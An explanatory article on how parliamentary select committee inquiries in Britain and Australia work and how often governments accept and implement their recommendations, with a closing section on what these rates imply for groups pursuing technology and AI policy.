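# How much parliamentary inquiries shape technology policy

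## How a parliamentary inquiry works

A parliamentary inquiry is an investigation of one subject by a select committee, a group of members whom a parliament appoints to examine a subject or a government department. The committee asks for written evidence, questions witnesses at hearings, and usually ends by publishing a report with recommendations, most of them addressed to the government. British parliamentary journals first mention a select committee in 1571. The present British system dates from 25 June 1979, when the House of Commons voted by 248 to 12 to create twelve committees, each covering a government department. According to Norton's *Departmental Select Committees*, the plan appealed because it gave backbenchers (MPs without a government post) something constructive to do while giving the committees "no coercive powers".

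Committees have no power over policy. The House of Commons guidance for witnesses (2022) says that a committee "can't require anyone to act". It can only recommend what the government or another body should do.

### Types of committee

Almost half of the select committees in the Commons are departmental, according to *Select committees*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank. Each departmental committee follows the spending, administration and policy of one department, while other committees work across departments. The House of Lords, the unelected second chamber, has investigative committees on broad themes and appoints temporary ("ad hoc") committees, which study one issue for about a year and then dissolve. Joint committees draw members from both houses. Ministers, whips and others on the government payroll cannot sit on select committees, though former ministers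 can.

Some temporary joint committees examine draft bills, according to UK Parliament's *Select committees*. This pre-legislative scrutiny takes place after the government has published a bill but before it has introduced it in parliament, so ministers can still change the text without conceding an amendment in debate.

Once a bill is before the Commons, a different kind of committee, now called a public bill committee, goes through it clause by clause and can amend it. Norton describes the predecessors of these committees as "creatures of government", with members following the same party lines as in the main chamber. The government has thus controlled the committees with power over the text of a law.

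In Australia, "select committee" means only a temporary committee, and permanent ones are called standing committees. Both do the work described here. The Senate, the upper house, has a legislation committee and a references committee in each subject area, according to the chapter *Committees* in its procedural manual. When a Senate committee recommends a change to a bill already before the Senate, the Senate can act on it directly and usually does. But most recommendations need new legislation or action by the executive, which the Senate cannot deliver on its own.

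Judge-led public inquiries are separate from parliamentary inquiries. In Britain a minister sets one up, typically after a disaster or scandal, and appoints a chair from outside parliament, often a serving or retired judge, who has the legal power to compel evidence. Their recommendations do not bind the government either. Beyond the Vote (2025), a site that summarises parliamentary documents, describes a December 2025 letter in which the government conceded that ministers often accept such recommendations and then fail to carry them out. That record is no guide to how select committees' recommendations fare.

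### From the choice of subject to the report

Commons committees choose their own subjects within their remit. Lincoln Policy Hub's guide for researchers, *Engaging with Parliament* (2021), says that ideas usually come from the chair, the members or the staff and only occasionally from the public, though people who know the staff well may get a chance to suggest a topic. In the Australian House of Representatives, a minister normally refers the subject to the committee. The idea may still have started with the committee, and the two sides negotiate the details, according to Brennan's *Analysing government responses to committee reports*. A minister who has helped to write the terms of reference (the statement of what the inquiry will cover) is probably more willing to accept the report and more likely to have already had plans on the subject.

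The committee then publishes its terms of reference and a call for written evidence, to which anyone may respond. The House of Commons asks for short, original documents that keep to the terms of reference, offer facts from the author's own work or experience, and set out what the government should do and why. It also invites suggestions for questions to put to ministers, so an outside group can influence a hearing without appearing at it. A committee need not accept a submission or publish one it has accepted, and authors need permission to publish theirs before the committee does. Parliamentary privilege prevents anyone from using formal evidence as the basis of a lawsuit or prosecution against the witness.

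Officials do much of the daily work. A clerk, called a secretary in Australia, advises on procedure and runs a small staff, who handle submissions and invite and brief witnesses. The committee can also appoint specialist advisers, often academics in the field. The members decide whom to hear. They may pick people whose submissions interested them or look for someone to fill a gap, and some witnesses have not sent in a submission. Because the choice has been uneven, *The effectiveness and influence of the select committee system* (2019), a report by the House of Commons Liaison Committee, which is made up of select committee chairs, repeated a target of at least 40% women among witnesses committees were free to choose.

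A hearing usually lasts up to two hours. The chair runs it, and the members ask the questions. Witnesses don't give slide presentations and seldom make an opening statement. Staff tell witnesses informally beforehand what is likely to come up, and witnesses can send further information afterwards.

Civil servants speak for their ministers, who have the last word on which official represents them. The Cabinet Office's *Giving Evidence to Select Committees* (2014), known as the Osmotherly Rules, tells officials to keep to facts and explanation and to avoid discussing alternative policies or their own advice to ministers. Hearings are therefore a poor way to find out what a department was already planning.

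Almost all committees may "send for persons, papers and records", and they can require answers and take evidence on oath. They rarely use these powers formally. White points out in *In contempt* that the power to summon does not reach ministers, MPs or peers, and that only the House as a whole can punish a refusal. Even an order from the House can fail to bring a witness in. The Hansard Society's *Will they come when you do call for them* recounts how Dominic Cummings, who had directed the Vote Leave campaign in the 2016 referendum, declined an invitation to the Commons inquiry into "fake news" and then ignored the committee's formal summons. The House then ordered him to attend, and he still did not come. Most witnesses attend because refusing looks bad, or because they want to be heard.

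After the hearings, the committee prepares a draft report. In the Australian Senate, the secretary writes the first version for the chair. In the Commons, the chair presents a draft, and other members rarely offer rival drafts. The UK Parliament's procedural guide describes an informal discussion to settle differences, after which the committee goes through the text by paragraph or section. Committees agree the vast majority of reports without a vote. Chairs want unanimity because a report backed by every party is harder to dismiss, but reaching agreement can mean softening a recommendation that some members dislike. Australian senators who disagree can attach a minority report.

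Not every inquiry produces a report. A committee may just publish its evidence or write a letter. Commons committees cease to exist when parliament dissolves for a general election, and their unfinished inquiries stop. The Institute for Government warns that authors must resubmit any evidence the old committee had not published. The new committee decides whether to return to the subject.

### The government response and what follows it

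A British government department should reply to a committee's report within two months of publication. The deadline comes from the Osmotherly Rules, government guidance that Parliament has never endorsed, as Vize notes in the magazine Civil Service World. The rules cover reports from both houses. A minister told the Lords in a parliamentary answer that the same deadline applies to reports from joint committees unless the committee agrees to a longer one, and that a committee reporting on a draft bill may allow extra time to suit the bill's timetable. The Cabinet Office accepts that replies to complex reports may take longer but says that only exceptional circumstances justify a delay of more than six months.

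Departments often miss the deadline. In an answer in March 2026, the Leader of the House of Lords said there had been 29 late responses to Lords reports since September 2024 (Parallel Parliament, *House of Lords*, 2026). That figure excludes three committees whose reports are usually timed to the stages of bills.

The Australian Senate gives the government three months to respond to a committee report, under a resolution passed on 14 March 1973. Since 1994 the resolution has also called for a reply to minority reports. In the resolution's first five years, the government tabled only one response that complied with it, according to a history page of the Australian Senate. Governments then made their own promises. *Government Responses to Parliamentary Committee Inquiries* (James 2009) reports that the government promised in 1978 to respond within six months, shortened this to three months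 in 1983, and reaffirmed the three-month period in 1996. For reports by House of Representatives committees, however, the current period is six months, according to Gill (2023), writing for the Australian Parliamentary Library. Gill found no apparent penalty for failing to reply. By March 2026, responses to about 130 reports across the two houses were overdue, according to *Lack of courage* (2026) by the independent MP Kate Chaney.

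In Britain, the government normally replies on matters of substance in a Command Paper, a document it presents to Parliament. If the reply contains new policy, other departments usually have to agree to it first, so a sympathetic minister cannot always accept a recommendation alone. The Australian government responds to each recommendation separately, and may agree, agree in part, agree in principle, only "note" it, or reject it. The House of Commons Liaison Committee has complained to the British government about responses that do not directly address committees' recommendations.

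Some committees follow up by publishing a further report on the government's response or calling the minister back as policy develops. But Malcolm Aldons, a former secretary of Australian committees, whose work James reviews, found that committees rarely check whether anyone has carried out their recommendations. In 2019 the House of Commons Liaison Committee recommended that every British department send its committee a yearly memorandum on progress.

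### From a submission to a change in policy

An outside group that sends evidence to an inquiry hopes that its submission will change a recommendation, that the government will accept the recommendation, that someone will carry out the action, and that the action would not have happened otherwise. *Acceptance* means that the government response agrees with a recommendation, in full or in part. *Implementation* means carrying out the recommended action, whatever the response said. *Counterfactual influence* is the part of the outcome that would not have happened without the inquiry or the submission. These do not always occur together. A government can accept a proposal and shelve it, reject one and adopt it two years later, or accept advice to do what it was already doing.

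It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a submission changed a recommendation, because committee members settle the text in private. Committees read all the evidence they accept and quote some of it in their reports, but a quotation shows only that the committee found the passage useful. The committee might have made the same recommendation anyway, because many other groups proposed it or because the chair had favoured it from the start. Better evidence would be a distinctive proposal that appears in only one submission and then in the report.

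Acceptance is hard to measure because of how both government responses and committee recommendations are worded. A government that "agrees in principle" may be accepting a recommendation or politely rejecting it. Committees can also make recommendations easy to accept by asking for little. Aldons therefore doesn't count "soft" recommendations, such as those urging the government to continue with something. He rates a report effective if the government accepts at least half of the remaining recommendations and has carried out, or committed to carrying out, at least half of those it accepted. A report can also qualify if the government implements one key recommendation.

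Aldons regards implementation as more important than acceptance, and it is harder to trace. The action may come years after the report, under another minister or another name. If neither the committee nor the department keeps track, a researcher has to reconstruct what happened. An accepted recommendation with no visible result may have been abandoned, or the government may be waiting for a suitable bill.

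Counterfactual influence is the hardest kind to establish, because governments were often already planning the action. The Liaison Committee wrote in 2000, in a passage James quotes, that comparing reports with replies does not separate a recommendation "already halfway to implementation" from one that changes minds. Counts of accepted recommendations can therefore overstate what committees achieve. They can also understate it, because officials follow an inquiry from its first day and a department that expects criticism may act before the report appears, a pattern known as anticipated reactions.

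An Australian case shows how difficult it is to tell whether an inquiry influenced policy. A Senate committee began an inquiry into rural water use in October 2002 and finished it in August 2004, after 11 public hearings. By then, federal and state governments had set their own agenda for water reform. The Sydney Morning Herald judged that this had made the inquiry largely irrelevant, but James thinks the inquiry was probably a catalyst for the reforms. The dates fit both views. Choosing between them would take evidence from inside government, such as papers written before the inquiry began or candid interviews with the officials involved.

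An inquiry can change a law even if most of its submissions change nothing, so knowing the inquiry's effect would not tell a contributor whether their own submission mattered. A submission makes a difference only if all four events happen, and each one lowers the odds. As an illustration, if each event had an even chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, one submission in sixteen would make a difference.

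Some people doubt that the chain is the right test. In 2001 the upper house of New South Wales tried Aldons's method on two of its own committee reports. It found the method useful for spotting badly drafted recommendations and promises that needed following up, but too narrow as a measure of what inquiries contribute, since they also bring problems into the open and let people be heard. Aldons has replied that he cannot see how subtle influence can exist when a government rejects a report's key recommendations, unless there is compelling evidence for it. That is a fair demand of anyone who claims to have changed a decision. But his method would miss a case like the water inquiry, if James is right about it, because the governments acted before the committee had recommended anything.

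## Counts of accepted and implemented recommendations in the UK

Most of the success rates quoted for British select committees come from *Selective Influence* (2011), by Meg Russell and Meghan Benton of University College London. They worked with House of Commons staff and studied seven committees between 1997 and 2010: Business, Defence, Foreign Affairs, Health, Home Affairs, Public Administration and Treasury. Labour governed for the whole period.

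Commons select committees probably published almost 1,500 inquiry reports in those years, according to *The impact of house of commons select committees*, a summary by the Nuffield Foundation, which funded the study. The reports contained almost 40,000 conclusions and recommendations, about 19,000 of them aimed at central government.

Russell and Benton sampled reports from the seven committees they studied and picked out 1,831 recommendations to central government. For each one, they recorded the kind of action the committee wanted, such as publishing information or changing the law, and the size of the change. They found the matching passage in the government response and graded it on a five-point scale: accepted outright, accepted in part, neither accepted nor rejected, rejected in part, or rejected outright. Finally, they looked for evidence that the government had done what the committee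 asked.

The government accepted 40% of the recommendations in full or in part, but only 12% in full. It rejected 33% and gave no clear answer or no answer to the remaining 27%.

*Influencing the Penal Agenda?* (Birkett, 2018) explains why vague replies are common. Government responses are public, and ministers don't want to admit in them that they were unaware of a problem or had done nothing about it. Most responses are therefore noncommittal or say that work is already under way. How researchers count these replies can change the result more than anything the committees did.

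### How coding rules change the result

The same 1,831 recommendations give very different success rates under different definitions of success.

| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 1,831 |
|---|---|---|
| Full acceptance only | 218 | 12% |
| Full or partial acceptance, leaving out action that began during the inquiry | 626 | 34% |
| Full or partial acceptance | 728 | 40% |
| Full or partial acceptance, plus lukewarm or mixed replies | 1,025 | 56% |

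Each of these definitions is defensible. Counting only full acceptance is harsh, since a government that adopts most of a proposal has clearly changed its position. But partial acceptance can mean that the government adopted the easy half of a recommendation and dropped the half that an outside group had argued for.

The 34% figure leaves out 102 recommendations on which the government had begun to act while the inquiry was still running. The department may have already planned this action, but the government may also have taken some of it in anticipation of the inquiry's findings. Birkett gives an example from the Commons Justice Committee's 2013 inquiry into women offenders, where the government began to act before the committee had reported. Excluding all 102 recommendations would leave out any cases like this along with action that was already planned, and the government's replies alone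 are not enough to tell them apart.

The 56% figure adds 297 replies that were lukewarm or mixed. A sympathetic reply that promises nothing may lead to action later, but it is weak evidence of success. The 40% figure is the most useful of the four for comparing committees or types of recommendation, but it is not the share of recommendations that changed the government's mind.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as one recommendation. A committee may use a single numbered paragraph to ask a department to publish its data and to amend the law. If the department agrees only to publish, researchers can record one partial acceptance, or one acceptance and one rejection. Caygill split such paragraphs into separate requests in *An Assessment of Post-Legislative Scrutiny Recommendations in the UK Parliament*, a study of inquiries into how existing Acts had worked. Splitting allows researchers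 to match each request with its own reply, but gives more weight to reports that put several requests in one paragraph.

### From acceptance to implementation

Russell and Benton could judge implementation for 1,334 of the recommendations. The government carried out 44% of these (about 587) in full or in part.

The 44% implementation rate is a share of all the recommendations whose outcome could be measured, whatever the government had said in its response. It would therefore be wrong to multiply it by the 40% acceptance rate and conclude that about 18% of recommendations lead to action. The higher implementation rate also does not show that governments did more than they had agreed to do, because the two percentages have different bases: 587 recommendations were implemented, fewer than the 728 accepted.

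The implementation rate for the whole sample could be anywhere from 32%, if the government carried out none of the other 497 recommendations, to 59%, if it carried out all of them. The true figure is probably nearer 32% if the unmeasurable recommendations were mostly vague ones, such as a call to give a subject "greater priority", because a department can satisfy such a request without changing anything.

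A government can act on a recommendation years after the report, so the count of implemented recommendations also depends on how long the researcher waits. But the longer the wait, the more other causes could explain the change.

### Which recommendations succeed

According to the Nuffield Foundation's summary, committee recommendations were more likely to succeed if they called for a small policy change or for the government to continue what it was doing. About 40% of recommendations were of this kind. Around a third of the recommendations for significant changes succeeded. If "significant" covers everything beyond a small change, these rounded figures imply that the smaller requests succeeded about half the time.

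A success rate of one in three for substantial changes is higher than expected given the committees' lack of formal power, but some of those changes would probably have happened without the committees.

Russell and Benton also used a regression to estimate how much each feature of a recommendation mattered to its acceptance when the other features stayed the same. Caygill reports that requests for disclosure and for guidance were significantly more likely to be accepted. A department can usually meet these requests without new money, legislation or the agreement of other departments.

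Calls for legislation did not differ significantly from other recommendations in the regression, but this is weak evidence that asking for a new law makes no difference. Only 4% of the recommendations, or about 73 of the 1,831, called for legislation, so only a large difference would have shown up. The regression also controlled for the size of the change. If calls for new laws tend to fail because they ask for a lot, those failures would show up as an effect of size rather than of legislation. A group seeking a new law would still face the difficulty of asking for a large change.

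Caygill expected that calls for legislation would matter more in post-legislative scrutiny, in which a committee examines whether an Act is achieving its aims. Caygill examined all 20 full inquiries of this kind in the two houses between 2005 and 2017 and coded 504 recommendations to central government. Caygill expanded Russell and Benton's scale for the size of a change to six steps, partly because their middle category combined requests for more money with requests to amend an Act. The stronger the action a committee called for, the more likely the government was to reject it.

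Caygill also concluded that the committees generally produced weaker recommendations, which governments were more likely to accept. This makes it hard to compare committees by success rates, because those that press for unpopular reforms will look less successful even if the few reforms they win matter more.

Russell and Benton judged that fewer than one report in ten had set the agenda by raising a subject the government was not already dealing with. Most inquiries followed an existing debate. About 20% of recommendations concerned the government's flagship policies, according to the Nuffield Foundation.

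### Earlier counts of 5% and 60%

Two earlier British studies found acceptance rates far from 40%. Hawes (1993), whose work Caygill summarises, found that the government later accepted 60% of committees' recommendations on environmental policy. Hindmoor, Larkin and Kennon (2009), in *Assessing the Influence of Select Committees in the UK*, studied the Commons education committee between 1997 and 2005. By their count, the government accepted 46 of its 1,022 recommendations, or 5%.

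Much of the gap between the education committee's low figure and the environmental committees' figure is probably due to how governments word their replies, rather than to the environmental committees being twelve times as persuasive. According to Birkett, the education department seldom rejected a recommendation outright or openly welcomed one. It usually claimed to be dealing with the matter already. If only a clear welcome counts as acceptance, nearly all of those replies are excluded. Russell and Benton's 40%, by contrast, includes recommendations that the government had already begun to act on during the inquiry.

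Hindmoor and colleagues also checked whether recommendations later appeared in legislation, but they did not measure other kinds of action, such as guidance, spending and changes in administrative practice, where committees most often succeed. They acknowledged these limits, calling their indicators proxies and adding interviews with members, ministers and officials. The 5% is best read as the share of recommendations that the department openly agreed to, a measure much narrower than the committee's influence.

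Hawes used case studies and interviews as well as government responses, and concluded that influence can be indirect and slow to appear. A researcher who follows a subject for years will find successes that the government's first response did not promise. Counting lukewarm and mixed replies as acceptance raises the acceptance rate in Russell and Benton's data to 56%, so coding alone could explain most of the gap between 40% and 60%. The choice of subject and period could explain the rest.

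### After the 2010 reforms

Since 2010, MPs have elected the members of Commons select committees by secret ballot. Party whips had previously controlled the choice. The committees also became much more visible in the press. Civil Service World's *The increasing importance of Parliamentary select committees*, a 2014 opinion article, cites research by Democratic Audit in which press mentions of the Home Affairs Committee rose from 302 in 2010 to 2,033 in 2012. Mentions of all the committees together rose to between two and a half and three times their 2010 level within four years.

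Birkett's count for the Justice Committee in the 2010–15 parliament gives no sign that acceptance rose, as it should have if independence and publicity made governments more willing to agree. Birkett coded 424 conclusions and recommendations from fifteen inquiries that the committee itself had highlighted as important. The government accepted 68 outright (16%) and 51 implicitly or in part (12%), for a total of 28%. It rejected 122 (29%), usually without saying so directly. It neither accepted nor rejected another 134, and did not mention the remaining 49 in its response.

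The drop from 40% to 28% does not show that committees had become weaker, because Birkett counted conclusions as well as recommendations, while Russell and Benton counted only recommendations. Many conclusions ask for nothing the government could accept, so including them lowers the rate. The selection of inquiries probably raises it, since a committee is likely to highlight its successes. Birkett considers the results broadly consistent with Russell and Benton's figures for the Home Affairs Committee, whose remit included justice until 2007.

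Four of the fifteen inquiries produced identifiable action, such as a further review or draft legislation. Birkett's account of them shows that the acceptance rate is a poor measure of an inquiry's results. In 2012 the committee examined joint enterprise, a legal doctrine under which a court can convict several people of one crime without proof that each took a direct part. Campaigners and victims' groups had raised concerns about it. The government accepted two of the report's six conclusions and recommendations, rejected one and ignored three. It refused to consult on the new law the committee wanted. Even so, prosecutors got new guidelines, and the Crown Prosecution Service published the number of joint enterprise cases, previously unknown, for 2012 and 2013. It had not updated the figures by the time Birkett wrote.

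An inquiry into missing people in the same year did better. It began after constituents wrote to the committee about the problems families faced when a relative disappeared. The government accepted seven of ten conclusions and recommendations and issued clearer guidance. The committee also got the two changes in the law it had asked for, one in the Presumption of Death Act 2013 and the other in the Guardianship (Missing Persons) Act 2017, five years after the inquiry. A count that stopped at the end of the parliament in 2015 would have missed the 2017 Act. Both Acts started as private members' bills, which individual members introduce instead of the government, so a search of government bills would have missed them.

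The government accepted at least part of 16 of the 33 conclusions and recommendations from the inquiry into women offenders, a higher rate than for joint enterprise, but the results were weaker and partly faded within two years. It published a six-page strategy, set up an advisory board that included outside experts, and promised annual progress reports, but only one appeared, in 2014. It also declined to protect a network of women's community centres from changes in how it paid for probation services.

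Birkett found that the committee had most influence when it examined niche subjects or subjects it had chosen itself. It had less influence when it examined the government's flagship reforms, on which ministers had already staked their reputations. On a neglected subject, a committee can propose something that no minister has yet opposed.

Birkett covers only one committee under one coalition government, so the figures can't replace a count across the whole system. Such counts are scarce, perhaps partly because nobody involved has much reason to make them. In its study of committees in the 2010–15 parliament, the Institute for Government noted that committees seemed uninterested in seeking feedback on their work, while the government gains little from an evaluation that credits parliament.

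### The Public Accounts Committee

The Commons Public Accounts Committee examines whether departments spend money well, with support from the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. Elston and Zhang report on a London School of Economics blog that departments formally accept nearly 90% of its recommendations, compared with 40% for departmental committees. They say the committee has an advantage because the head civil servant of each department is personally responsible to it for spending, and because the Treasury shares its interest in value for money.

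The government also reports on its progress in carrying out recommendations. In December 2010 the Commons passed a motion calling on departments to carry out the recommendations they had accepted and on ministers to explain any they had not. The Treasury published the first progress report in January 2012. Its *Treasury Minutes progress report* (June 2026) covers recommendations going back to the 2010–12 session.

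Elston and Zhang used these reports to follow recommendations for almost a decade. Their journal article, *Implementing Public Accounts Committee Recommendations* (2023), tracks all 615 that the committee made in 2010–12. On the blog, they focus on 524 actions that the government had accepted. By November 2020, departments had reported 93.7% of these as implemented. The government had withdrawn its agreement to 2.7%, and newer reports or policies had superseded another 1.5%.

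Because the 93.7% is a share of accepted actions, the two rates can be multiplied, which would mean that departments carry out about 84% of what the committee recommends. It would be unfair to compare this with Russell and Benton's 44%, because they judged implementation themselves, while the 84% relies on departments' assessments of their own work.

Elston and Zhang found signs that some departments were generous in marking actions complete. In 2011 the committee asked the Department of Health to clarify its rules on personal budgets in social care and to develop a complaints process. The department accepted, changed its target date three times, and then declared the action complete without the new appeals system it had promised. The environment department agreed to release the information it used to judge local flood plans, but closed the action early by pointing to material that was already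 public. Elston and Zhang did not check the quality of every action, so these examples can't be used to estimate how far the 93.7% figure overstates the truth.

Elston and Zhang had both a first target date and a completion date for 110 actions. Departments finished about a third of these within six months either side of the target, and two-thirds within twelve months. Changes to internal management, guidance and the control of public bodies progressed fastest and furthest. Research and data work was slowest, and departments tended to report it as complete before the results were known.

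The committee's success is a poor guide for someone who wants new regulation. A request to manage a contract better usually fits a department's existing aims, while a request to regulate an industry may require ministers to change theirs. The reporting system is a better lesson because a public record lets people see which promises are behind schedule, even when departments write the record themselves.

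### Technology policy

Russell and Benton's sample included no committee that mainly covered science, the media or the internet, and the period it covered ended before governments began writing rules for social media or advanced AI. Whether the results apply to technology policy therefore depends on whether technology recommendations resemble those in the sample.

An AI safety group might want a committee to recommend disclosure or guidance, such as publishing the results of the government's tests on AI models or issuing guidance to departments that buy AI systems. There is no obvious reason why such recommendations should fare worse in technology than in health or defence, unless the information is commercially secret or bears on national security.

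A recommendation to license AI developers, or to let a regulator block a model's release, by contrast calls for a large change and a new law. The best starting estimate in the British counts is the one-in-three success rate for significant changes. That is probably too high for a proposal that conflicts with a flagship policy, given what Birkett found at the Justice Committee. It may be too low where ministers have not yet taken a position, as can happen with a new technology. One of Birkett's fifteen inquiries covered European proposals for data protection, which is close to technology regulation, but it was not among the four most influential.

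Committees can also review a technology law after it passes, through post-legislative scrutiny. Since 2008, departments have had to send the relevant Commons committee an assessment of each Act three to five years after its passage. The assessment of the Online Safety Act 2023 is therefore due between October 2026 and October 2028. But the committee doesn't have to take it up. Caygill found that committees had carried out full scrutiny of only two of the seventy Acts from 2010 to 2013 that should already have had a departmental review. An outside group seeking such scrutiny would first have to persuade a committee that the Act deserved its time.

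Slow implementation may matter more for technology than for most subjects. In May 2026 Mian, the head civil servant of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, wrote to the Public Accounts Committee with new dates for five of its recommendations. *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (Mian, 2026) attributed the delays to limited resources and a reorganisation, according to a summary by the website Beyond the Vote. The department moved a framework for buying AI to September 2026 and a measure of outdated government technology to that autumn. The summary links the five recommendations to a report on the government's use of AI, but the letter's title refers to cyber resilience. A count that records only whether an action was eventually completed would hardly reflect a delay of some months. But developers replace AI models several times a year, so the same delay can leave guidance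 describing systems that are no longer being bought.

All these rates leave out the chance that a committee adopts a group's proposal, and they include recommendations that would have become policy anyway. An AI safety group planning its work with the British counts should therefore treat them as an upper limit on what one submission can achieve through formal recommendations. It needs other evidence of influence that never reaches a government response.

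## Counts of government responses in Australia

Australian committees often get no government response to their reports, whereas British committees usually get one, even if it is late or vague. A count of the Australian committees' results therefore has to begin with how many reports the government answered.

The most systematic count covers the period between the 2001 and 2004 federal elections, under John Howard's Liberal–National coalition government. In *A statistical analysis of government responses to committee reports*, Monk put 496 reports by Senate, House and joint committees in random order and went through 196 of them to find 76 that qualified. A report qualified only if it recommended new government action, which excluded reports that simply endorsed a bill or a building project. Like Aldons, Monk also ignored individual recommendations to "continue" existing policy and those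 addressed to companies or independent regulators.

Monk classified each reply by its content because the headings in government responses did not always match the text below them. Monk counted full agreement, partial agreement and statements that the government was still considering the idea as acceptance. Agreement "in principle" counted as rejection, since it implied that the government planned nothing new. A reply that action was already under way also counted as rejection, unless the action had begun after the committee tabled its report. Monk conceded that this last rule is arbitrary and misses cases where the government acted early because it expected the committee's recommendation.

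The government responded to 54 of the 76 reports (71.1%) and accepted at least one recommendation from 48 of them (63.2%). The mean acceptance rate across reports was 35.2%. Each report counts equally in this mean, whether it made two recommendations or fifty, and unanswered reports count as zero. Without the unanswered reports, the mean would be about 50%. The government accepted nothing from 28 reports. It did not respond to 22 of these, and it responded to the other six without accepting any recommendations.

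Monk's 35.2% is close to the 34% in the main British count when action begun during an inquiry is left out.

One accepted recommendation is a low bar, since the longest report in the sample made 89. In a companion paper, *Beauty is in the eye of the beholder*, Monk argues that a report is effective if at least one of four groups considers it effective: the government, parliament, people with a stake in the inquiry, or voters. Monk also defends the use of counts, arguing that one or two famous successes can make committees in general look more effective than they are.

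### Committee type and party control

Joint committees had a mean acceptance rate of 54.0%. The rate was 30.5% for Senate legislation committees, which mostly examined bills, and 22.4% for House committees. It was 13.6% for Senate references committees, with which Monk grouped temporary select committees.

At the time, the opposition had a majority on references committees and the government had one on all the others. References committees were among the few public bodies that an opposition could control, and the opposition used them to challenge ministers. One inquiry in the sample, "A Certain Maritime Incident", examined the government's false claim that asylum seekers had thrown children overboard. An opposition that wants to expose a minister may not care whether the minister accepts its recommendations. The 13.6% is therefore a poor measure of what these committees achieved for their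 members, but it is a reason for caution if an outside group wants the government to adopt a proposal.

Joint committees had the advantage that both chambers had agreed to set them up. On average, 93% of their members supported the report without adding comments. But agreement and a government majority were not enough to produce a high acceptance rate. House committees had both, with only one dissent by one member in ten reports, and their rate was still well below that of joint committees. Monk suspects House committees held safe inquiries, because they had the largest share of replies saying action was already under way. Those replies count as rejections under Monk's rules, so the grading explains part of the low House rate. Ten reports are also too few for a precise estimate.

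### Agreement, press coverage and length

To separate these influences, Monk used a logit regression, which suits yes-or-no outcomes. The outcome was whether the government accepted at least one recommendation. The baseline was a joint committee report with four recommendations, support from ten of twelve members and roughly average press coverage.

| Change to the starting point | Chance of at least one acceptance |
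|---|---|
| No change | 76% |
| All twelve members agree | 93% |
| Only eight of twelve agree | 43% |
| Eight recommendations instead of four | 90% |
| Two recommendations instead of four | 64% |
| Heavy press coverage | 96% |
| No press coverage | 73% |
| Senate references committee instead of joint | 14% |

A report with more recommendations is more likely to have at least one accepted because it has more chances. For the 48 reports that had at least one accepted, Monk ran a second regression on the share of recommendations accepted. Longer reports had a smaller share accepted, but only if they came from House committees or dealt with how agencies ran themselves. Cross-party agreement helped predict whether the government would accept any recommendations, but it dropped out of the second model because it did not help predict the share accepted.

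Monk scored press coverage from 0 to 10, according to how many of five newspapers mentioned a report within two days and how close to the front page the stories ran. "Heavy" coverage in the table means a score of 5, roughly a page-four story in four of the papers. The average score was 1.39. In the second model, heavy coverage was also associated with a share of accepted recommendations about 21 percentage points higher. This doesn't show that publicity changes ministers' minds, because newspapers prefer subjects on which ministers are already under pressure.

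Monk used the two models to estimate how unanimity affects the number of recommendations a government accepts. In one example, a joint committee of 20 has nine recommendations, and its eight opposition members object to some of them. If the government members keep all nine and allow a minority report, they can expect the government to accept 4.8. Dropping one recommendation to win everyone's support raises this to 5.0, but dropping two lowers it to 4.4. These differences are small for a model built on 76 reports, but they illustrate a risk for outside groups, because a committee seeking unanimity may drop the recommendation they wanted.

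Monk later published a larger version in a journal, covering 100 reports. The government had answered 68% of them, according to Brennan, close to the earlier 71.1%. In *Committee Inquiries in the Australian Parliament and their Influence on Government*, Monk reports that the government accepted three of the eleven majority recommendations in an average report, or 27%. This need not conflict with the earlier 35.2%, because the new figure gives long reports more weight. Monk now found that a report's most important characteristic was how much it affected the government's reputation, with the breadth of political support also relevant. The first version had no measure of reputation, and committee type and press coverage may have partly served as proxies for it.

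The journal version adds that the government carried out about two and a half of the three recommendations it accepted per report, so most of the recommendations that failed were never accepted. It also reports that the government accepted virtually no recommendations from minority reports. A proposal that appears only in a sympathetic senator's dissent is therefore unlikely to succeed through the government response.

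### House committees and two smaller parliaments

Brennan's count covers 22 reports by House standing committees in the 2013–16 parliament, with 258 recommendations. By about January 2018 the government had answered 13 of the reports (59%). It had accepted 39 recommendations in full or in part, which is 15% of the total but 31% of those it had answered. The government took 676 days on average to answer the 13 reports, and some of the unanswered reports were newer than that, so some replies probably came later.

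The New South Wales government, by contrast, answered all 16 lower house committee reports in Brennan's sample within eight months and accepted 53% of their 212 recommendations. Brennan could not tell whether the committees had earned more respect or had just asked for less. Unlike Monk, Brennan did not remove easy recommendations, so modest requests could account for much of the difference.

*Committees in a unicameral parliament* (Concannon, 2013) examines whether having a majority affects how a government treats committees. It compares two governments in the Australian Capital Territory, which contains Canberra and has a single-chamber parliament that then had 17 members. The same Labor chief minister led both, a minority government from 2001 to 2004 and a majority government from 2004 to 2008. No standing committee had a government majority in the first period, but three of the five did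 in the second.

Acceptance hardly changed between the minority government, which accepted 247 of 514 recommendations in full or in part (48%), and the majority government, which accepted 237 of 543 (44%). Both answered about 95% of reports. They differed most clearly in speed, with 13% of the minority government's replies taking more than six months, compared with 34% of the majority government's. Concannon had expected government-controlled committees to succeed more often because they would make easier requests. This result and Monk's figures for House committees suggest that government control does little by itself to raise acceptance.

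The averages do not show how much the rate of full agreement changed for some committees between the two assemblies. It rose from 26% to 44% for the public accounts committee and fell from 62% to 34% for the legal affairs committee. Both committees had a non-government chair and members from three parties throughout, so party control cannot explain either change. The subjects they examined may have mattered more.

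### Overdue responses

The Speaker of the House of Representatives publishes a schedule of outstanding responses to House and joint committee reports. Brennan analysed the mid-year schedules from 2008 to 2017. In every one, more than half of the reports whose deadline had passed had no government response. The government never answered more than 19% on time, even after the House extended the deadline in 2010 from three months to six.

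The record was no better in 2025. The House of Representatives' *Procedural Digest No. 5* (2025) records that the Speaker presented a schedule showing the status of government responses at 21 November. The schedule listed 67 unanswered reports, according to the newspaper article *Antisemitism in universities and gambling ad ban among ignored reports*. In the previous year, the government had answered only four reports in full and on time.

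A government spokesperson told the newspaper that ministers and departments were taking the time they needed to give substantive responses on significant policy matters, and that the Labor government had cleared a large backlog left by its predecessors. An inherited backlog could explain some delay after Labor took office in 2022, but it is a weaker excuse for late responses to reports completed since then.

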